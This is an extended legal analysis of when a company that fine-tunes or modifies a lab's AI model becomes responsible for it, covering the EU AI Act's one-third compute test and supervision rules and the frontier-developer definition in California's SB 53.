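To apply the one-third test, the partner needs to know how much compute was used to train the original model, which the lab may keep secret. If the partner cannot reasonably be expected to know this figure and cannot estimate it, the Guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

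The fixed line is usually much lower than the relative one, so a partner can become a provider with less compute if the lab does not disclose how much it used to train the original model. For example, a partner that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 5 × 10^25 has used 10% of the original compute, well below the relative line of 1.7 × 10^25. If the lab does not disclose its figure, the fixed line applies instead, and the same partner exceeds it and counts as the provider.

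The difference is even greater for models below the systemic-risk tier. A small company could reach the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP by running about 26 H100s for a month.

The lab does not appear to have to tell the partner how much compute it used. Providers must describe their computing resources in the documentation they keep for the AI Office, but the European Commission's list of what they must tell companies that build on the model does not mention compute.

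A partner that holds the weights can count them and, if the lab has published the number of training tokens, use the second formula to estimate the figure. A partner that can make this estimate must use it instead of the fixed threshold. The Guidelines do not specify how reliable the estimate must be if the partner has only outsiders' guesses about the training data.

The lab and the partner can settle the point more simply in the licence. The lab need not reveal exactly how much compute it used to train the original model. If it confirms that the figure was at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a partner that plans to use 5 × 10^24 FLOP knows it will stay below a third of the original compute.

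The following table applies the compute test alone. The line in each case is in brackets.

| Original model | Partner's modification | Share of original | Is a partner that knows the original figure the provider? | Is a partner that cannot know or estimate it the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 0.5% | No (6.7 × 10^25) | No (3.3 × 10^24) |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10% | No (1.7 × 10^25) | Yes (3.3 × 10^24) |
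| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Yes (1.7 × 10^25) | Yes (3.3 × 10^24) |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, not a systemic-risk model | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 22% | No (3 × 10^24) | Yes (3.3 × 10^22) |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP, designated a systemic-risk model | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 42% | Yes (2 × 10^24) | No (3.3 × 10^24) |

In the last row, the partner benefits if the original training compute is secret. The Commission can designate a model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the fixed threshold is then higher than a third of the compute actually used.

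### Which computation counts

The annex to the Guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For a model outside the systemic-risk tier, it includes only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a systemic-risk model, and for deciding whether a model is one, it is the cumulative total of all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative figure includes:

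- all computation that updates the weights, in the main training run and in fine-tuning
- the generation of unpublished synthetic data (training material that a model produces)
- the compute behind any existing weights that the developer starts from or merges into the model.

It does not include:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and adversarial testing
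- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers during training
- the training of a parent model used in distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another.

The choice of definition can change a partner's result. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, all of it in weight updates, and the partner uses 2.5 × 10^24 to generate private training texts and 10^24 to train on them. If the narrower definition applies, only the 10^24 counts toward the one-third test, so the modification is 11% of the original. But all 3.5 × 10^24 counts toward the systemic-risk threshold. If the original were a systemic-risk model, the compute used to generate the texts would also count toward the one-third test. The Guidelines include no example like this, so a partner close to a threshold should calculate both figures.

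The rules on inherited weights and distillation can also produce very different compute totals for similar products. If a partner starts from the lab's weights, the lab's 5 × 10^25 FLOP counts toward the new version's cumulative total. If it instead trains a smaller model from scratch on outputs from the lab's model, it does not count the 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only its own training compute and, if the outputs are private, the compute used to generate them. Assuming the smaller model is itself a general-purpose model, the partner would probably be its provider under the ordinary definition, whatever share of the lab's compute it used, because it has developed a model of its own.

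A developer may estimate compute by any method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. It must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin does not raise the threshold, so a partner that estimates its share at 40% cannot subtract 30% to get below it.

Two estimates near the limits of the margin can still give a misleading ratio. Suppose the lab reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the partner reports 1.4 × 10^25, or 28%. If the lab's true figure is 30% lower and the partner's is 30% higher, the real share is 52%. A partner that wants to stay below a third in the worst case would need to keep its own estimate under about 18% of the lab's. The Guidelines do not require this caution or address what happens if an honest estimate is wrong.

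### When the total passes 10^25 but the modification is small

The fourth row of the table shows a gap in the rules. The lab used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train its model, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and the partner adds 2 × 10^24. The partner knows the lab's figure, and its added compute is below the one-third threshold. But its version is built on the lab's weights, so the cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. If the lab had done the additional training itself, it would have to notify the Commission. The Guidelines do not specify who must notify the Commission when a partner does the training.

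There are arguments for each of three answers:

- **The partner is responsible.** The underlying test asks about a significant change in systemic risk, and moving a model into the highest tier could be one. On the other hand, the tier depends on a presumption about compute, and 22% more training may have changed the model's abilities very little.
- **The lab is responsible.** This would follow from Orrick's view of smaller changes. But it would put the lab in the highest tier because of work that it did not do and may not know about. The Commission counts only the provider's own development, and work done on its behalf, as part of the model's lifecycle.
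- **Neither is responsible for the additional duties.** The partner has not become a provider, and the lab's own model is still at 9 × 10^24.

The last answer fits the current text best if only the compute total has changed. It is also the least satisfactory, because nobody would have to assess the risks of a model that the Act presumes to be among the most advanced. If tests show a substantial increase in dangerous capabilities, the partner is the better choice of provider, since the one-third figure is only an indication.

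A partner in this position should test its version against the original and ask the AI Office for its view. The European Commission says technical compliance dialogues with providers are the Office's preferred first step for clarifying questions.

The result changes if the lab has not disclosed its compute and the partner cannot estimate it. For a model outside the highest tier, the fixed threshold is then 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The partner's 2 × 10^24 FLOP is about 60 times that, so the partner is clearly the provider, but it cannot calculate whether its model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

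Merging creates a similar problem with almost no new training. If a partner merges two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Guidelines do not specify which model is the "original" for the one-third test.

### Whether repeated modifications add up

Partners often update a model several times. Suppose a partner further trains a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in three rounds of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each round uses 16% of the original compute, and the three together use 48%. Orrick notes that the Guidelines do not specify whether such rounds count together, and advises partners to track them because the Act emphasises the model's whole lifecycle and cumulative compute.

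The Guidelines refer to "the modification" in the singular, so a partner could argue that the test applies to each round separately. But the compute from each round should be added together if each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced. The final model contains the results of all three rounds, and the test is fundamentally about how far that model differs from the lab's. Counting the rounds separately would also let a partner avoid the rules by dividing one large training run into parts. In this example, the total after two rounds is 1.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold, and the partner would become the provider in the third.

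The answer is different if the partner makes separate versions for three clients, each starting from the lab's original. No version then has more than 16% additional training, and the percentages are not added together.

Successive modifications by different partners are harder to assess. If one partner uses 10^25 FLOP to modify a model and passes the result to another that uses the same amount, the final version has had 40% more training, but neither partner has crossed the threshold on its own. The Guidelines do not cover this case. They assess each modifier by its own modification, which suggests that neither becomes the provider.

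If the first partner had used 2 × 10^25, it would have become the provider of a new model with a total of 7 × 10^25. That model would presumably count as the original for the second partner, so the second partner's threshold would rise to about 2.3 × 10^25.

### The duties of a partner that becomes the provider

The partner becomes the provider of only the modified model. The lab remains the provider of the original, so both companies have duties.

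The partner's duties under Article 53 cover only the modification. Its technical documentation and the information it gives companies that build on the model need to describe only what it changed. Its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data it used for the change. Recital 109 describes this as complementing the documentation that already exists. A partner from outside the Union must also appoint a representative in the Union under Article 54.

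If a partner modifies a model released before 2 August 2025 so much that it counts as a new one, and releases it in December 2026, the partner would have to comply at once, while the lab would have until August 2027. The partner might then have to add to documentation that the lab has not yet written.

If the original was a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the partner must meet all the additional duties in Article 55.

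Recital 109 could support a narrower reading, because it says a modifier's obligations should be limited to the modification. The Guidelines apply that limit only to the Article 53 duties. This makes sense in practice, because the partner cannot test the risks of its training separately from the model it trained.

The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission applies to the partner too. A partner that plans to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP knows in advance that it will exceed the threshold, so the notice may be due before training starts. The notice should state the compute that triggered the duty, to two significant figures, and explain how the partner estimated it. A partner that relied on the fixed threshold can report its own compute, even though it does not know the lab's.

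Like any provider, the partner can argue that its version does not belong in the highest tier. It must show that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, and it may use benchmark results to do so. The Commission says this standard will rise as models improve, so the argument may succeed for a version of an older model that newer ones have clearly surpassed.

### Which text of the Guidelines applies

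Publications give different dates for the Guidelines, which could suggest that the test has changed. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025, as does the law firm DLA Piper. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, says the Commission enacted them in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives both 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026.

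Part of the confusion probably comes from the procedure. The Commission approved the content of a draft in July 2025 and may have formally adopted it in November. Mayer Brown's July date is exactly one year after the approval and looks like an error.

The rules appear to be the same despite the different dates. BioDiritto's summary contains the same one-third test, fixed thresholds for unknown compute and presumption for modified systemic-risk models. The European Commission's answers to common questions repeat the test and the fixed thresholds.

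The paragraph numbers are also unreliable. In the July 2025 text, the one-third criterion is in paragraph 63, but other passages cite it as paragraph 60. The definition of training compute is in paragraph 118 but is cited as paragraph 115. A licence that relies on the test should therefore cite section 3.2 and the annex by their headings, and specify whether later amendments apply.

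## Who answers in the EU for smaller changes and for the partner's product?

The cloud company that trained a lab's model on legal documents used 0.5% as much compute as the original training, far less than the third that would normally make it the provider of the new version. But the new version was trained on texts the lab never used, and it may behave differently. Neither the AI Act nor the Guidelines specifies who has to document those texts or test the result. Orrick infers that the lab does, although the lab may not know what the cloud company did. Responsibility is clearer for the finished legal assistant. The cloud company is normally its provider because it built the assistant and sells it under its own name.

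### Responsibility below the threshold

Orrick reasons from the purpose of the documentation duties. Fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks. If nobody updates the documentation, authorities and companies that build on the model will rely on an outdated description. The partner has no provider's duties, so only the lab is left to update it. Orrick also notes that the standard forms for model documentation and for the public training summary both call for information about modified or fine-tuned models.

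The documentation form in the transparency chapter of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is weaker evidence than it seems. One field is for the name of the original model if the documented model is a modification of another. A partner that has become a provider would fill in that field, but it doesn't require a lab to list its partners' versions. Labs that sign the code promise to update their documentation for new versions of the same model, but the dispute is over whether a partner's version is still the same model.

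The European Commission's definition of a model's lifecycle favours the lab. It covers development by the lab or on its behalf, and the Commission says "different considerations" apply when another company modifies the model. On a literal reading, the cloud company's version is neither part of the lab's model nor a new model with its own provider.

Another passage of the Guidelines supports a middle position, in which the lab considers foreseeable modifications when it assesses its own model but does not examine every partner's version. The Commission gives a partner above the threshold its own risk duties because the lab cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the lab can foresee the effects of many smaller modifications. A lab that licenses its weights for fine-tuning should therefore test, for example, whether a little further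 training stops the model from refusing to help with weapons.

The middle position fits the text best, but it leaves a gap in the documentation. The lab describes only its own training data, and the cloud company doesn't have to publish anything. A legal publisher whose commentaries the cloud company used would not find them in any public summary, although it could still sue under copyright law. The AI Office could try to close the gap by adopting Orrick's view, but to fine a lab, it would have to show that the lab intentionally or negligently breached a duty that isn't stated in any text.

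### Commitments under the code of practice

Labs that sign the code's safety and security chapter accept more specific commitments for their systemic-risk models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a family of versions, including versions fine-tuned for different purposes. When a lab assesses systemic risk, it has to consider all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. The chapter does not exclude versions that partners made, and a lab would struggle to justify leaving out one that millions of people used.

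Several of the commitments depend on what the lab knows about its partners. A lab that signs will:

- monitor the model after release, for example by collecting user feedback, watching software repositories and public forums, and recording breaches of its use restrictions
- update its risk report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety case no longer holds, for example because the model has had further training, gained new tools or entered very different products
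- tell downstream modifiers and other third parties how to report serious incidents to the lab or the authorities
- keep a description of how the model fits into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it.

The deadlines for reporting incidents also depend on when the lab learns that its model was involved. From that day, the lab has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If the cloud company's assistant plays a part in a serious breach on 1 March, and the lab first learns of this from the company on 20 March, the lab can report as late as 25 March and still meet its commitment.

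A lab that keeps the weights and fine-tunes them for customers can see the training data and test each version. If it hands over the weights, the partner can retrain them in private, and Orrick points out that the Act does not require modifiers to tell the lab anything. The lab could argue that it was not negligent about changes it could not have discovered. The AI Office could reply that the lab chose to hand over the weights and could have made sharing information a condition of the licence. In the code by Samwald and colleagues, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and downstream modifiers, possibly through agreements to share information about risks. This is a statement of principle, and the code sets no minimum terms for such agreements.

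### What a contract can and cannot do

For modifications below the threshold, Orrick advises labs to write these terms into their licences:

- prompt reports of any modification or fine-tuning
- a right for the lab to audit the partner
- documentation that is sufficient for the lab's own duties under the Act
- payment of the lab's costs for updating its disclosures
- compensation if the partner's breach leads to a fine for the lab
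- limits on the kinds of modification the partner may make.

In the cloud company's licence, these terms could mean 30 days' notice of each training run, a description of the data and compute, and an agreed set of safety tests before release. The parties could also cap the partner's total additional compute at 15% of the original. The partner would then stay below a third of the original even if both companies' estimates were wrong by the 30% the Guidelines allow.

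The partner benefits from good records too. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, describes a cautious approach in which a company documents every modification, even where the Act may not require it. If the Commission later lowers the threshold or decides that a small change was significant, the company will already have most of the paperwork.

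A contract cannot change whom the AI Office may fine, so a lab that is the provider cannot escape a fine by showing that its partner promised to do the work. It can only try to recover the money from the partner. National law determines whether a promise to reimburse a regulatory fine is enforceable, and the partner may be unable to pay. For example, a fine of €300 million would be more than seven times the annual turnover of a partner that earns €40 million. For a large lab, the rights to information and to stop a dangerous modification are therefore worth more than the promise to reimburse.

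Tight control could also make the lab responsible for the partner's version, because work that a partner does on the lab's behalf counts as the lab's own development. If the licence lets the lab choose the data, approve every run and take over the result, the partner may look like a contractor, and the lab would then have to document the new version as its own. A right to veto unsafe changes should not have this effect, because the partner still decides what to build.

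Labs that publish their weights under a free licence have less room to impose such terms. To keep their exemption from some documentation duties, they must let anyone modify the model freely. The European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. General requirements to report every modification or submit to audits would be hard to justify under that exception.

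### The difference between a model and a product

The Act does not draw a precise line between models and AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* proposes one for current AI. The model is the trained weights and the architecture, the structure that determines how the weights work together. The system is the model plus everything around it, including at least an interface for inputs and outputs.

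A partner can alter a product's behaviour considerably without touching the weights. The cloud company might:

- write standing instructions that tell the model to answer as a litigation specialist
- connect it to a database of judgments, from which the software adds relevant passages to each question
- give it tools to send emails or file documents
- add a filter that blocks some answers, or remove one that the lab recommended.

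None of this uses training compute, so it counts as zero under the one-third test, but it can still matter more than fine-tuning. A model that can only draft a court filing poses a different risk from one that can also submit it. Under the code, a lab therefore has to consider the software that it can reasonably foresee others building its model into.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a Chinese criminal case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than with the underlying model because it found that the components they had added elicited the content. The case does not bind anyone in the EU, but a partner should expect a similar argument if its own instructions or tools cause the harm.

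Companies that do similar technical work can classify themselves differently. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4, using its own instructions and clients' internal documents. The company concluded that it was a downstream provider, meaning the provider of a system that contains someone else's model, but not of the model itself. Unique AI, a Swiss company that offers AI agents to banks and insurers, also did not change the model's weights, but it concluded after obtaining a legal opinion that it was a distributor for most clients.

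The IT company's view is easier to defend. Under the Guidelines, a company that integrates a model into a system and puts that system on the market may be the system's provider. Unique AI adds functions of its own, whereas a distributor only passes on a finished product. Both companies exclude high-risk uses, so the difference has mattered little so far. It would matter much more if a client used the product to select staff.

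### When a partner becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Besides rebranding a high-risk system, a company can become the provider under Article 25 by substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or by changing another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in its conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects either compliance with those requirements or the system's purpose.

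In one case from CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds in performance and attendance data, and adds analysis of video recordings. If the original assessment did not cover these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer becomes the provider. CERRE is a research centre whose series on the Act received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

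CERRE finds smaller changes harder to classify. For example, the retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or adjust the scoring and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that is significantly more or less accurate. How these changes are classified depends largely on which changes were anticipated in the original assessment, so a vendor can reduce the need for a new assessment later by defining the first one broadly.

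A partner that builds on a general-purpose model is more likely to fall under the rule on intended purpose. In another of CERRE's cases, a company uses a general-purpose chat system to build a recruiting tool. It writes a prompt template, sends in job descriptions and CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. This makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not trained a model.

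The result is less certain if the company gives all its staff a general assistant and the HR department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. That view suits large sellers of general-purpose tools, but it is reasonable because an employer may not know how each employee uses the assistant. AI agents add to the difficulty because an agent might start sorting applicants as a step in a wider task, without anyone having chosen that purpose for it.

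A change to one product can also affect others that rely on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds. An update that improves the scores may be permissible on its own and still make the other two less reliable, because their developers tested them with the old scores. A partner whose product depends on a lab's model has the same problem whenever the lab updates the model. The partner's contract should provide for advance notice and enough time to test the new version.

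Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to the following dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are covered by EU product safety laws, such as medical devices.

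Systems on the market before the relevant cut-off can stay there without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly. Neither the recital on this rule nor CERRE's paper settles whether replacing the lab's model with a newer one counts as a significant design change. According to CERRE, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026 on high-risk classification, substantial modification and responsibilities along the supply chain.

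### Who supervises the product

The same regulation rewrote Article 75, which determines whether the AI Office or national authorities supervise a partner's product. The AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, or if their providers belong to the same undertaking. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model.

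The rule on common development has four exceptions, which leave these systems to national authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I
- systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice.

The following table applies the rules to some typical products.

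| Product | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own chatbot | AI Office | The lab provides both the model and the system |
| The cloud company's legal assistant, after light fine-tuning | National authorities | The lab still provides the model, and the cloud company provides the system |
| The same assistant, after the cloud company has become the provider of its modified model | Probably the AI Office | The cloud company now provides both, although the lab did most of the model's development |
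| A partner's assistant within a very large online platform | AI Office | The rule on platforms applies whoever made the model |
| The lab's own system for managing a power grid | National authorities | The exception for critical infrastructure applies |

The AI Office's powers also cover companies that use such a system, but only if they are its provider or belong to the provider's undertaking. National authorities still supervise a law firm that uses the lab's chatbot.

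Where the AI Office is in charge, it can inspect premises in the Union, demand access to the system and impose fines. To enforce its decisions, it can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a national authority that needs a model's documentation to supervise a product can also ask the Office to request it from the lab.

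### A partner that owns part of the lab

Partners often invest in the labs whose models they sell, so it matters whether a partner and a lab belong to the same undertaking. Article 75 does not define "undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form, and can include several companies. In its 2009 *Akzo Nobel* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a parent and its subsidiary form one undertaking if the parent exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. The Court presumes this influence if the parent owns all or almost all of the subsidiary's shares.

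No such presumption applies to a minority stake, so an authority has to prove decisive influence from the facts. In *Toshiba* (2017), for example, the Court upheld a finding that a shareholder with 35.5% of a joint venture had exercised decisive influence over it together with the majority owner. The evidence included veto rights over the venture's business plan.

Suppose a partner owns 20% of a lab, appoints one of its nine directors and has a long contract to host the lab's models. The two companies are probably separate undertakings, because the partner cannot determine how the lab behaves on the market. National authorities would supervise the partner's assistant, while the AI Office would supervise the lab's own chatbot built on the same model. If the partner's stake also gave it a veto over the lab's budget and business plan, and it used that veto to steer the lab, the AI Office could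 supervise both products.

This assumes that the competition law meaning applies. The Court used that meaning for data protection fines in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), but the data protection regulation has a recital that expressly refers to it. It is still the most likely reading of Article 75, whose purpose is to place products and models under one supervisor when one business controls both. Either way, belonging to the lab's undertaking affects only who supervises the partner's product and does not make the partner the provider of the lab's model.

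### Complaints about the lab

A partner that cannot get the information it needs from a lab can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the procedure, which opened on 31 July 2026. The partner must allege that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, so the complaint can concern the lab's copyright policy or cybersecurity as well as missing documentation.

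The partner completes a form in any official EU language, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider and gives reasons, preferably with evidence such as a written request to the lab. Labs that sign the code of practice promise to answer requests for necessary additional information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Missing that deadline helps to show that the lab has withheld information the partner is entitled to, though it does not in itself infringe the Act.

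Only providers of AI systems built on a general-purpose model can use this complaint channel. A host that only offers access to the model may not qualify. A company that calls itself a distributor, as Unique AI does for most clients, would first have to explain why it is a provider. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. A partner that depends on one lab may hesitate to complain, because the lab could guess its identity from the facts. Individuals with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

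A lab cannot use this channel against a partner it suspects of concealing modifications, and has to rely on the audit rights in its licence.

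## When does a partner become a frontier developer in California?

A partner becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 only by training a model, so serving or renaming the lab's model is never enough. How much training is required is less clear. The better reading is that the partner must use more than 10^26 operations of its own. Under a competing reading, the lab's computation also counts toward that threshold, so a few hours of fine-tuning one of the largest models would make the partner a frontier developer.

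Very few partners could reach 10^26 operations alone. At the speed and utilisation the European Commission assumes for an H100, a partner would need to run about 78,000 of these chips for a month.

### The wording of the two definitions

Both definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. Subdivision (i) sets the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Subdivision (h) defines the frontier developer, and each of its phrases matters to a partner:

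- The developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company can therefore qualify on the day a run starts. The law firm guide Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* adds that a company that has once qualified for a model keeps its duties for that model.
- The model must be "a frontier model", and so also a foundation model, which has to be designed for general output. As under the EU rules, a partner that turns a language model into a narrow transcription tool could argue that its version no longer qualifies.
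- It must be a model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" a certain amount of computing power. This phrase ties the computation to a particular company.
- The amount is whatever would meet the specification in subdivision (i). This sends the reader back to the definition that counts the original training run.

The last two phrases pull in different directions when the lab carried out the original run and the partner the fine-tuning.

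The definition also largely leaves developers to decide how to count computation. SB 53 has no equivalent of the annex to the EU's Guidelines, so it does not specify whether the computation behind synthetic training data counts, or how accurate an estimate must be. It is clearer than the Guidelines about repeated training, because it includes "any subsequent" fine-tuning. A partner that runs three rounds of training, each using 4 × 10^25 operations and starting from the previous round's weights, has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total and is a frontier developer on either reading.

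### Whose computation counts

On the own-compute reading, a company that fine-tunes a model has "used" only the operations it ran itself. If the drafters had wanted to cover everyone who trains a model whose total exceeds 10^26 operations, they could have ended the definition after "a frontier model". Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. This argument is good but not decisive, because the rest of the definition has another function. The words "intends to use" cover a developer whose training run has started but not yet passed the threshold.

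The inherited-compute reading relies on subdivision (i), which counts the original training run without specifying who carried it out. The phrase "a preceding foundation model" is also broad enough to include another company's model. In a comment on *More on SB 53*, a post published in the Out of Control newsletter before the bill passed, a reader asked why someone who fine-tunes a model would not have to count the original run.

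The two subdivisions fit together if subdivision (i) determines whether a model is a frontier model and subdivision (h) determines which company is responsible for it. Suppose a lab trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, and the lab used all of it. So the rule on later fine-tuning has a purpose on the own-compute reading too, because it stops a lab from staying under the threshold by training in stages. The inherited-compute reading, by contrast, requires "the person has used" to mean that the person or anyone before it used the computing power.

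The own-compute reading is also easier to apply. A partner knows how much computation it used but may not know how much the lab used, and SB 53 does not require the lab to disclose that in its transparency report. The Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions and asked for ones that let a company determine before training whether the law covers it. That instruction guides future changes and does not interpret the current text, but it shows what the Legislature thought a workable definition should do.

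### Evidence from the Legislature

The clearest official explanation is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. It describes a frontier developer as a person who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". A small company that fine-tunes a licensed model has no such access, so the description favours the own-compute reading. But it paraphrases the statute loosely, because the statutory test is based on using compute rather than having access to it. A cloud company may have access to enormous computing power and use almost none of it for training.

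An earlier draft of the bill also supports this reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the hearing on 16 July 2025, describes a version that covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. That definition had no clause about the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The drafters added the clause before the final vote, which suggests that they cared whose computation it was, but they may equally have added it to clarify how the law treats a developer partway through a training run.

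The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, as saying that the bill applies only to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 operations, and that these companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. That description does not fit a company that spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning. The quotation deserves less weight than its source suggests, because Wiener's office probably wrote it about an older version of the bill. It also refers to a power for the Attorney General to adjust the bill's scope, which the amendments of 5 September had removed.

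The enacted text contains a better statement of purpose in its findings, where the Legislature says it wants to address the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The inherited-compute reading would burden those companies whenever they fine-tuned a large enough model.

Before the vote, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained that the bill ignored companies that adapt other companies' models. They asked the Legislature to recognise the roles of these "downstream developers" and to state that a lab's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), included the complaint, so members knew of the problem, but the enacted law has no provision on it. The omission is weak evidence of what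 members intended, since they may have thought the wording already clear or preferred not to address the matter.

### How SB 1047 treated fine-tuning

Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, expressly covered fine-tuning. It would have required outside audits and safety protocols before training, and prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

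According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, until 2027 the bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold for original training.

SB 1047 would also have assigned responsibility by the cost of fine-tuning. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentator's summary, a company that spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning would have been responsible for the resulting model. Below that amount, the original developer would have stayed responsible.

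For a model trained with 10^26 operations, California's threshold of 3 × 10^25 was 30% of the original training compute, close to the one third that the EU later chose. But California's threshold was fixed, so a partner modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would have reached it with only 10% additional compute.

This history is the strongest support for the own-compute reading. SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53, yet it left the lab responsible for models with only small modifications. If SB 53 counted inherited compute, any company that fine-tuned a frontier model, however slightly, would become a frontier developer. SB 53 would then reach further than the bill Newsom had vetoed for its approach, even though the committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The drafters could also have reused SB 1047's clause on fine-tuning, but did not. A court might still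 give a vetoed bill little weight, since legislators often abandon wording for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers take steps to prevent downstream misuse. Latham & Watkins notes in *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. So when a partner falls outside the definition of a frontier developer, its responsibilities do not automatically pass to the lab.

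### Commentators disagree

Out of Control argues for the own-compute reading. The post concludes that SB 53 puts no obligations on companies that fine-tune someone else's model, because the person who trains the model must also be the one who used the computing power. A company with more than $500 million in revenue could therefore avoid the law by licensing a model and customising it, which the post predicted most large companies would do anyway. It also predicted that California would legislate again if this became common.

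In the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) concludes that the statute seems to count the computation used to train the base model. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Outsiders could not easily check, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much computation it used.

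Curl treats this as a reason to refine the definition, but it is also a reason to doubt the inherited-compute reading. That reading would affect more companies than the example suggests, because SB 53 places some duties on frontier developers of every size. A start-up with ten employees could become a frontier developer and have to meet those duties.

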